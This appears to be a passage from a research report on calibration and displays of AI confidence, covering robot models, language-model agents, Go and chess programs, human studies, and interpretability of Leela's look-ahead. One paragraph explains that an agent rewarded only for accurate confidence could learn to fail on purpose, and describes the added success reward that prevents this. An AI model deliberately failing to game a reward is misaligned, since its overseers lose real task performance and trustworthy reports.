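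| Robot model and setting | Raw action probabilities, averaged | Network on action probabilities: final result | Network on action probabilities: TD | Network on internal state: final result | Network on internal state: TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
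| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Temporal-difference training had the best Brier score in every row and improved nine of the ten pairs, but some of the gains were modest. The Franka data contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25, not much worse than the best result of 0.215. A better Brier score also didn't always mean better separation of successes from failures. For UniVLA's internal state, the Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.100, but the AUROC, which measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

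### Whether a robot's action probabilities are useful

Researchers have disagreed about whether a robot's action probabilities contain enough information to predict success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, conclude that these probabilities can be informative even if no separate network is trained. They averaged the probabilities of each model's selected action tokens and compared this with the results of 500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks. For some models, such as OpenVLA, calibration error tended to be low when the success rate was high.

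By contrast, SAFE, a failure detector that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the robot model's internal state. According to Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, Gu's team found the action probabilities insufficient. The raw averages in the table above support that view, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.48 on the unseen tasks. But the table also shows that a network can extract useful predictions from the same probabilities. For OpenVLA in simulation, the network using only action probabilities did better than the one using the internal state. This matters for commercial models whose internal state outsiders can't see.

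Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Zollo and Zemel mostly studied confidence before the first movement, and looked at expected calibration error (ECE). A model can get a low ECE just by showing its overall success rate before every attempt. Zollo and Zemel found that this explains part of their result but not all of it.

They also found that calibration improved until the robot was about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse again. Confidence also differed most between successful and failed attempts around the middle of the task. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still assign a high probability to its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

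One correction that is simpler than temporal-difference training applies Platt scaling separately to each of the seven parts of a movement, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper, and then averages the results. The calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between parts, and the separate corrections reduced the overall expected calibration error (ECE) by almost 20 percent in some cases. The corrections used only 100 labelled attempts at a time.

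The other correction needs no results. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and the method averages the robot's confidence across them. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40 percent, with smaller and less consistent effects for other models. Averaging removes noise caused by wording, but it can't detect an error that all 20 versions share.

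### Rewarding an agent for accurate confidence

A language-model agent can learn to state better probabilities itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to write an action and a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The confidence refers to the success of the whole attempt. Once the attempt ends, each step earns a reward of

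1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and Y is the final result. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. The agent therefore does best by stating its true chance.

An agent trained on this reward alone could learn to fail on purpose, because certain failure is easy to predict. An agent that has a 20 percent chance of success and states it correctly gets 0.84 on average, but one that always fails and predicts failure with certainty gets 1. Hathidara's live training also gives a reward of 1 for success. If the agent states its true chance of success, p, the average total is then 1 + p², ignoring small terms for format and for the spread of the confidences, so a higher chance of success always raises the average reward. In practice, the agent's success rate stayed at about 20 percent.

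In live training, the agent practiced for 120 rounds in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In each round, it made six attempts at each of four tasks. Four versions of the reward lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control rewarded only for success and correct formatting didn't improve.

Much of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, as Hathidara points out. The agent mainly learned that it usually fails. Only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. A screen that always showed 5.7 percent would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

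The better evidence is whether confidence separates successes from failures. In a different experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts in ALFWorld, in the text adventure TextWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the AUROCs:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and text length only | After training, with step and length removed |
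|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained confidence. Step number is a strong clue because failed attempts last longer. In the live ALFWorld runs, 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failures were about four times as long as successes. A late step therefore probably belongs to a failed attempt. The last column removes what step number and output length can explain, and the confidence still does better than chance, so the agent did learn something beyond those two clues.

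Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, because an agent can get a good overall AUROC just by being confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones. In ALFWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. The agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared when measured over the full attempt.

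The training method helps explain this. Hathidara chose training tasks likely to give a mix of successes and failures, but all six attempts at a task still sometimes ended the same way by chance. When all six fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first. This teaches the agent to give lower confidence on the task, but not to distinguish between attempts at it.

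For percentages beside options, the within-task comparison is more relevant because all the options at one decision belong to the same task, so knowing that the task is hard doesn't help anyone choose between them. An agent that showed 20 percent beside every option in hard tasks and 80 percent beside every option in easy ones could be calibrated, but its percentages would be no guide to its choices, though they would help a user decide which tasks to take over from the start.

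Hathidara also tried six forms of the reward in WebShop, and their AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88, were too close to tell apart. AUROC measures only the ranking, so these results don't show that every form produces calibrated numbers. One of the six, 1 − |c − Y|, isn't a proper scoring rule. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success maximises its expected reward under this form by stating 100 percent.

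### Judging a whole run

Zhang and colleagues' Holistic Trajectory Calibration estimates whether an agent's finished answer is right. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities of the entire run. These features cover how the probabilities change between steps, how unstable they are within a step, what they look like at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic formula combines them into one percentage, much as Watson combined its evidence scores.

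Using the whole run gave much better results on hard questions than applying temperature scaling to the last step alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reduced the ECE from 0.436 to 0.031. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64, so the improvement was almost entirely in calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.102 and the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.71.

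The method has limits when used to display an agent's options. It scores completed runs, so it doesn't score actions the agent didn't take. It also needs token probabilities, which users often can't get.

### Sets of acceptable actions

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach and returns a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing an acceptable one. The percentages themselves don't need to be calibrated. Suppose a planner has given percentages to its options in 99 past situations, and an expert has marked the right option in each. The developer wants a 90 percent guarantee:

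1. For each past situation, note the percentage that the planner gave to the right option.
2. Sort these 99 percentages from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Say it is 15 percent.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with at least 15 percent.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, the percentage for its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right option therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of ranking in the top 90 and staying in the set.

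Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo in 2023, which applies conformal prediction to robot planners built on language models. As Zollo and Zemel describe it, the robot asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous, with a statistical guarantee on completing the task. If a planner's options have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent and the prediction set contains the first two, the planner can ask a person to choose. If the probabilities are 95, 3 and 2 percent and the set contains only the first option, the planner can go ahead. Later researchers have used conformal methods to decide when a robot should ask a person for clarification, and to help robots adapt while they learn by imitation.

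The guarantee can hold even when the percentages are poor, so it doesn't make the 60 percent correct. Poor percentages do make the sets larger, and a set that contains every option satisfies the guarantee trivially. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80 percent of situations are easy and the set always contains the right option in those, the overall rate is 90 percent even if the set contains the right option in only half of the hard situations. A guarantee for one decision also doesn't extend to a whole plan. With five decisions at 90 percent each, the chance that all five sets contain the right option could be as low as 50 percent, so the developer has to calibrate on whole plans.

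Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when to stop a robot. They use the predictions made during successful attempts to set a limit for each moment of the task, and stop the robot if its predicted chance of failure exceeds that limit. At a 10 percent setting, the rule interrupts at most about one in ten attempts that would have succeeded. It doesn't guarantee that it will catch any particular share of failing attempts, because the limits are based only on successful ones.

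### When tasks or opponents change

All these methods depend on the future resembling the data used to build them. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues took a predictor for OpenVLA from the LIBERO simulation and applied it to the WidowX robot. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50 percent.

A formula fitted to one task can be poorly calibrated on another but still rank answers as well as a formula fitted to the new task. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. The ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a formula fitted to the exam itself, but the AUROC was about 0.64 for both. In such a case, Platt scaling with a small number of results from the new task may be enough to correct the percentages. Calibration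 transferred much better between similar tasks. A formula fitted to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, had an ECE of 0.070 on another set, HotpotQA, slightly better than one fitted to HotpotQA itself.

Fitting to many kinds of task helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to seven sets of questions combined and tested it on GAIA, which requires planning and the use of tools. This formula had a lower ECE than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), but a worse Brier score and AUROC. Its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 for showing 50 percent every time.

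The agent's own policy can change too. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used their predictor to choose among ten possible actions at each step in a simulation, which raised OpenVLA's success rate on three unseen tasks to 55 percent. But the predictor had learned the value function of the original policy. Using it to choose actions changes the policy, so its predictions need a new calibration test.

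When a game-playing program faces new opponents, its win probabilities may need only a simple adjustment. Suppose the program shows an 80 percent chance of winning from some position, and its probabilities are calibrated for opponents it beats half the time. Against stronger opponents, it wins only 20 percent of its games. If the mix of positions in won games stays the same, and so does the mix in lost games, the developer can correct the probabilities by subtracting ln 4 from their log-odds, which changes the 80 percent to 50 percent.

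An opponent who exploits a specific weakness breaks that assumption. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent at the end of games that the first adversary nearly always won. Platt scaling fitted to those games would change 99.5 percent to about 1 percent, which would be far too low against other opponents. The developer would have to give the correction more information, such as features of the position that reveal the weakness, and would need games in which an opponent had already exploited it.

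## How people read the numbers

A calibrated percentage can still mislead a viewer who thinks it measures the chance of something else. In *Analyze mode win percentage doesn't start at 50% for even games?*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, a player asks why the displayed chance of winning isn't 50 percent at the start of an even game, and whether the players' ranks affect it. Others reply that rank doesn't affect it. The number is KataGo's forecast for a game against itself from the current position, and one reply explains that it "isn't an estimation of your chance to win."

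The starting figure depends on the board and on the *komi*, the points that White receives for moving second. One user in the thread began a game on a small board with a komi of 5.5 and saw 63.7 percent for Black. That may be right for two copies of KataGo, but two beginners make mistakes that lose far more than a point or two, so Black's real chance in their game would probably be closer to 50 percent. One thread is too little evidence to tell how common this misreading is, but it is easy to make, since people naturally assume that a percentage shown on their own game applies to them.

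### A card game with a calibrated adviser

People can also understand a percentage correctly and still get less out of it than they could. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this with a card game and 703 people recruited online. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated a confidence that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. The player then saw the AI's estimate, for example 69 percent, and could revise both answers. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

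The AI's estimates were calibrated by design. Each estimate was paired with two equally common piles, one with more red cards than the estimate implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied which 21 cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw extra red cards from the redder pile and extra black cards from the other, which exaggerated the difference between the two. A "reversed" group saw samples skewed the opposite way, so the redder pile looked less red than it was. An "adjusted" group saw the same kind of cards as the reversed group, but with corrected AI estimates. Each group had about 100 people, of whom 79 to 91 remained after attention checks.

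Suppose the AI shows a 54 percent chance of red for two piles, one with 45 red cards (69 percent) and one with 25 (38 percent). The estimate is calibrated because the piles average 35 red cards out of 65. With the researchers' sampling odds, a player in the reversed group would see about 9 red cards out of 21 from the first pile and about 14 from the second. Players who go by the cards will guess black for the mostly red pile and red for the mostly black one. The AI shows 54 percent both times, so players can't learn from it that their guesses are backwards. They would do better to guess the opposite of what the cards suggest, but a sensible player wouldn't become less confident in red after seeing more red cards.

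The *maximum alignment error* measures this problem. Take two situations in which the player's confidence in red and the AI's are both at least as high in the second as in the first. Red should then be at least as common in the second. The error is the largest amount by which it is less common, which is 31 percentage points in the example. The measured values were smaller:

| Group | Maximum alignment error | AI's expected calibration error |
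|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Reversed, AI estimates adjusted | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it named the more common colour in the pile, to take luck out of the results. When a player's first guess was wrong, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the fair-sample and exaggerated groups than in the reversed group. But the reversed group's AI was the best calibrated of the three, so poor calibration can't explain why that group gained less.

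These groups also saw different cards, so their wrong first guesses came from different kinds of rounds. The adjusted group can be compared more cleanly with the reversed group, because only the AI's number differed between them. Using data from another 302 players, the researchers sorted rounds by the player's first confidence and the AI's estimate, then replaced the estimate with the actual share of red cards in each category. This is a form of *multicalibration*, or calibration within each of several groups of cases. In the example, a player leaning towards black would now see 69 percent, and a player leaning towards red would see 38 percent. The adjustment raised the share of final guesses that were right by about 2 percentage points, but the evidence for a gain was strong only in rounds where the first guess had been right.

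The same researchers had earlier proved that a misaligned AI limits how well people can do if they always give more weight to higher confidence. In this experiment, that limit was almost the same in every group, but the players' results differed more. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, perhaps how people weighed the two numbers.

Sometimes people hardly use the AI's number. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), participants followed 16 percent of the AI's recommendations when they were confident in their own judgement, a significantly smaller share than when they were unsure.

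### Predicting the agent and trusting it

If viewers understand how an agent evaluates its options, they should be able to predict its moves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent control a tank that had to attack an object in one of four areas each turn. One group saw bars showing the agent's action values, the future score it estimated for each attack, split into six sources such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. A second group saw maps of the objects that most affected those values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 moves before they saw the move and its explanation, so the bars could help only if participants had learned from earlier ones how the agent generally chose.

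The bars improved people's descriptions of how the agent worked, but they did not consistently help people predict its moves, and no group's predictions improved over the 14 moves. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing. On three moves, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Too much information seems to be part of the reason. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, also reports a disproportionately high mental load.

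The bars unexpectedly helped some participants find an error in the agent's values. Eight participants noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units, even though it never seemed to attack them when it had a choice. The agent had learned its values while it was still exploring with random moves, some of which hit friendly units, so the values were wrong for the trained agent, which no longer explored. All eight participants had seen the bars, though they were a small share of those who had.

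In *Loss in Value* (2025), Hamid, Dodge and colleagues analyse the predictions from one of their earlier studies, which used a larger relative of tic-tac-toe. The agent in this game predicts the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for every square and shows a score, which is the win percentage minus the loss percentage. The score ranges from −100 to 100 percent, according to the original paper on that study, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024). Like AlphaZero's expected outcome, this score isn't a probability of winning.

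The 69 participants made 17 predictions each. About half of the participants saw a revised display, which listed the five moves the agent had scored highest on its last turn. More than a third of this group praised the list in their comments. The list helped with three predictions, in which the game continued much as before and the agent's next move was likely to be among the previous five. In three others, the latest move had changed the game, and people with the list picked one of its outdated moves significantly more often than people without it.

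The researchers measured how much lower the agent had scored the predicted move than the move it played, a method from *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024). They would have missed most of these differences if they had only counted right and wrong predictions. However, they chose these six predictions after seeing the results, and the revised display included other changes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

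People praised the list even though it helped them on some moves and misled them on others, which shows why trust needs to be measured separately. Researchers have found similar gaps outside games. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident in an AI and more likely to accept its correct recommendations, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. A viewer who has seen a program lose several games after showing a 90 percent chance of winning will probably discount the next 90 percent, even if the losses were bad luck.

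A display can damage a working relationship without changing measured trust. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an agent that announced its intentions but sometimes abandoned them halfway. Trust ratings, on a scale with only two items, didn't differ significantly between groups, but people who heard the intentions spoken aloud reported a weaker bond with the agent. According to the paper, this was because they could hardly miss it when the agent announced one thing and did another.

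Judging which of several agents to rely on is a different skill. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six versions of a game-playing agent using displays of their move scores. The participants ranked the agents well overall, but needed a more detailed display to tell similarly good agents apart. The study was small and had no group that ranked the agents without the scores, so it can't show how much the scores helped.

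### Words instead of numbers

Language models often express uncertainty with a word such as "likely" instead of a percentage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 of these expressions into numbers, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers were close to the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. The human average is itself a poor guide to what a reader will understand, because some people take "possible" to mean almost zero and others nearly 50 percent.

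The models also gave higher numbers than people did for both "unlikely" and "likely". Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore think it is rarer than the model's estimate. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers. The warning also assumes that models use these words the same way when writing them as when interpreting them.

Their second experiment tests that assumption. Each model received a number, chose a word for it, and later turned the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

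Even the best result is too coarse for comparing close options. In this report's first example, A had a 62 percent chance of winning and B had 60, and a model would probably use the same word for both. Words are also harder to test, because a tester has to decide what frequency "likely" stands for before checking whether it is calibrated. Vague wording also doesn't necessarily help people tell which answers to trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers but didn't make people more accurate.

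### What a readable display should state

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) gives a real example of a bad label. In its naval game, two AI advisers recommended how many aircraft to send to attack and to defend, and 13 of the 26 players saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The score came from the log probability that the adviser's policy gave the recommended action, so it was a choice probability. But the questionnaire described it as how sure the AI was that the action would "lead to the best long-term outcome".

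The probability a policy gives an action can be very different from the chance that the action is right, since a badly trained policy may give 95 percent to a mistake. That could have happened in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately used poorly trained advisers in the easier games. They also asked players how high the confidence had to be for them to rely on the recommendation. A player who answered "at least 90%" was setting a threshold on a number that didn't measure what the question described. The analysis pooled players who saw the scores with those who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the "confidence" label did any harm.

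A readable display shows four things: the event, who acts afterwards, the population used to test the number, and how many cases the test included. The table compares a bare confidence score with an invented label for the same game.

| | Badly labelled | Well labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Confidence: 70%" | "70% chance of finishing with a positive score if you send 3 aircraft now" |
| Who acts afterwards | Not stated | "You make all later decisions, with both advisers' suggestions" |
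| Tested on | Not stated | "First-time players, medium difficulty, same computer-controlled enemy" |
| Number of cases | Not stated | "210 games at 65–75%, of which 143 (68%) ended with a positive score" |

The second row matters for the Go player's question because a position that gives KataGo a 63.7 percent chance of winning can give a beginner a much lower one. The third row covers a problem also seen in chess displays, where a formula fitted to one group of players can be wrong for another. With 210 games, the 95 percent interval around the observed rate runs from about 62 to 74 percent. With only ten games, seven of them successful, it would run from about 40 to 89 percent, and the player should give the number much less weight. The developer would also have to make the software carry out the recommendation in the test games, because players who choose for themselves would produce a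 biased sample.

The full label in the table may be too long for a player who has only 30 seconds to decide, as Parakh and Feigh's players did. A choice probability needs a shorter label, such as "the adviser picks 3 aircraft in 70% of situations like this; this is not your chance of winning". A designer could show the event the number refers to beside it, and show the other three lines when the player clicks.

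## What game play shows about the reasoning behind a move

From a good label, viewers can learn which event a percentage refers to, but not how the agent chose the move beside it. Suppose a chess program sacrifices a knight and soon wins. An observer can't tell from the move alone how the program chose it. It may have *looked ahead* and worked out that the opponent had to take the knight, which allowed checkmate. It may have *recognised a pattern* where the enemy king has few free squares and such sacrifices often work. Or it may have *recalled* the move from a recorded game that reached the same position.

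A percentage on the screen doesn't show the reasoning behind a move. If a program displays a 70 percent chance of winning for a sacrifice, it could have calculated that number by searching many continuations and averaging the results, by using a network to evaluate the position in one step, or by counting 70 wins in 100 old games with the same move. The number could be calibrated in all three cases.

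A win shows that the program can play well in positions like those that came up, against opponents like the one it faced. It may still lose to other opponents, as KataGo did to weak adversaries specially trained to beat it. A program can also win when its beliefs are wrong. One language model won a game of Regent Chess by capturing the royal piece on a square to which it had given no probability.

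### Positions that separate the explanations

To find out how a program chooses, a tester needs positions in which the possible methods lead to different moves. In the example, the tester could shift one black pawn so that the king can escape. The position looks almost the same, but the sacrifice now loses. The tester could also build a position that appears in no recorded game and in which a similar sacrifice wins.

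| How the program chooses | Original position | Pawn shifted, sacrifice loses | New position, sacrifice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls stored games | Sacrifice | No stored move | No stored move |
| Recognises a pattern | Sacrifice | Sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| Looks ahead | Sacrifice | Another move | Sacrifice |

Solving the original position, however often, doesn't show whether the program looked ahead, recognised a pattern or recalled the answer. The tester can shift the pawn to distinguish looking ahead from recognising a pattern, and use a new position to distinguish both from recall.

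One altered position isn't enough to identify a program's method, because every method sometimes fails. Suppose a program that looks ahead finds the right move in 90 percent of altered positions, and one that relies on patterns finds it in 30 percent. Out of 20 positions, the first should solve about 18 and the second about 6. If the program being tested solves 17, that result is more than 300,000 times as likely under looking ahead as under pattern recognition. If it solves 12, neither account fits well, and the program probably looks ahead in some positions but not in others. A real tester would have to estimate the two success rates, for example by running programs whose methods are known.

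Changing the rules is a stricter test of whether a program relies on recall. If the tester forbids castling, most stored openings become much less useful, but a program that looks ahead can apply the new rule at every step. Failures are harder to interpret, because a language model may have misunderstood the new rule or lost track of the pieces. The tester should therefore first check whether it can list the legal moves.

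ChessArena, a set of chess contests between language models, includes a "blindfold" mode in which the model receives only the list of moves so far and has to work out where the pieces are. If a model plays well when it can see the board but badly from the list, it has trouble tracking the position, which is a different weakness from choosing poor moves.

### What Game Arena measures

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where language models play games against each other. Google's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, explains that the platform was created partly because, on ordinary tests, it is hard to know whether a model is solving a problem or remembering an answer from the internet. Playing against an opponent helps because the opponent's moves lead to positions that nobody has written about.

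In the first chess contest, in August 2025, the models received only text and had no tools, according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom, a chess news site. Every pair of models played at least 40 games. The winner of the accompanying exhibition, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, Grok, had 1395. On the Elo scale, a rating lead of d points corresponds to an

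expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400)),

so a lead of 291 points means that o3 should score about 84 percent against Grok. A rating is therefore a compact prediction of results, and a tester can check it for calibration like any other outcome probability. With 40 games and no draws, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

A model's leaderboard rating doesn't show how it finds its moves. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that the "thoughts" of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which led the chess ratings at the time, reveal strategic reasoning about matters such as pawn structure and king safety. The leaderboard can't support that claim. The text of the thoughts does show that the models can discuss these concepts, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the discussion determined their moves.

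ChessArena reports that "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they move, generally play better than other models. This suggests that the reasoning helps, but the two groups may also differ in size and training. Testing the same model with the reasoning switched on and off would be a cleaner comparison.

Recall is most likely in the opening, since books and websites contain so many chess openings. The Spectator prints a game from the 2025 final in which o3 and Grok 4 followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for ten moves each. On move 11, o3 advanced a pawn and let Grok's bishop attack o3's queen, which had a rook behind it on the same diagonal. The article says that openings in such games often make sense, "presumably because" the models are repeating them, and that serious errors come later. This is a reasonable guess, but the middle of a game is also harder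 than the opening, so a player who remembered nothing could show the same decline.

A variant of the contest with chosen openings could separate the two explanations. The organisers would pick starting positions of similar difficulty, some from popular openings and others from rare ones. Each pair of models would play every opening twice, swapping colours to cancel out any advantage for White. If a model plays much better from the popular openings, it is probably relying on recall. If it plays equally well from both, recall of openings can't account for much of its strength.

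Even a rare opening may appear in a model's training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this by generating positions for its own chess test, and can generate harder ones as models improve. The model receives the position as text and can write up to a million tokens before it answers. It cannot recall a newly generated position from training, but the position can still contain a familiar pattern.

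### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Researchers can examine a program's computation directly when its code and network are public. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero this way in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off its search to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network didn't. Simple pattern recognition is least likely to be enough for these puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

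The network processes the board in 15 layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every square. In one experiment, researchers used a probe to predict the third move from these numbers before White had made the first. The probe was like those that Sobotka and colleagues trained to read an opponent's card from language models. It predicted the third move correctly in 92 percent of the puzzles. Similar probes on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15 percent, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

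As before, this shows only that the information is there. The network could, for instance, choose the knight move because of a pattern and work out the rook move as a by-product. To test for use, Jenner and colleagues had to interfere with the numbers and see whether the choice changed. Their method, *activation patching*, works as follows:

1. Alter the puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network prefers a different move.
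2. Run the network on the altered puzzle and save its internal numbers.
3. Run it on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The alterations in the first step follow the same logic as the shifted pawn. The researchers selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's.

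In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. The square that the researchers altered and the square where the first move lands would also be expected to matter. Among the other squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would turn 50 percent into 37 percent.

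A second intervention targeted a component of the network that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million similar connections, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50 percent to about 18 percent.

These interventions are strong evidence that the future move affects the present one, at least in these puzzles. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers chose hard puzzles that it solved. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz extended the work and found evidence that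 the network considers several lines. Cruz also found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

### When the network finds a move but plays another

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network by switching off its later layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first midway through the computation but not at the end. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. After filtering for hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

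The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move in up to 79 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the solved ones. Interventions also had an effect. In one forgotten checkmate, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent, and cutting the connection between the two squares reduced this to 1.0 percent. Someone who saw only the move the network chose would have concluded that it had overlooked the checkmate.

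In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own outcome probabilities were also better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A screen showing both kinds of probability would therefore show the highest choice probability for one move and a better winning chance for another. A viewer could use this disagreement to find positions where the network's choice deserves a second look.

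Sandmann and colleagues used human chess concepts to explain the bad choices, building on earlier studies of AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues (2022) had trained probes to look for such concepts in AlphaZero's network, and Schut and colleagues had worked on discovering new ones. Here too, a probe can show that the network contains information about a concept such as king safety, but not that this information influences the move. Jenner and colleagues add that neither AlphaZero study specifically looked for search or look-ahead.

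Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer's choices favour a concept. If P(m) is the probability of move m and c is a score for the concept, the preference is

Σ P(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

For example, if the network gives 70 percent to a move that makes its king 20 points safer and 30 percent to one that makes it 10 points less safe, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and late layers increasingly favoured safe ones. This fits the puzzle results, where 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and the network played a quiet move instead in 68 percent of cases.

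This is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened by *steering* the network, which means adding numbers at one layer to push its choices away from a concept. When they reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choices, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

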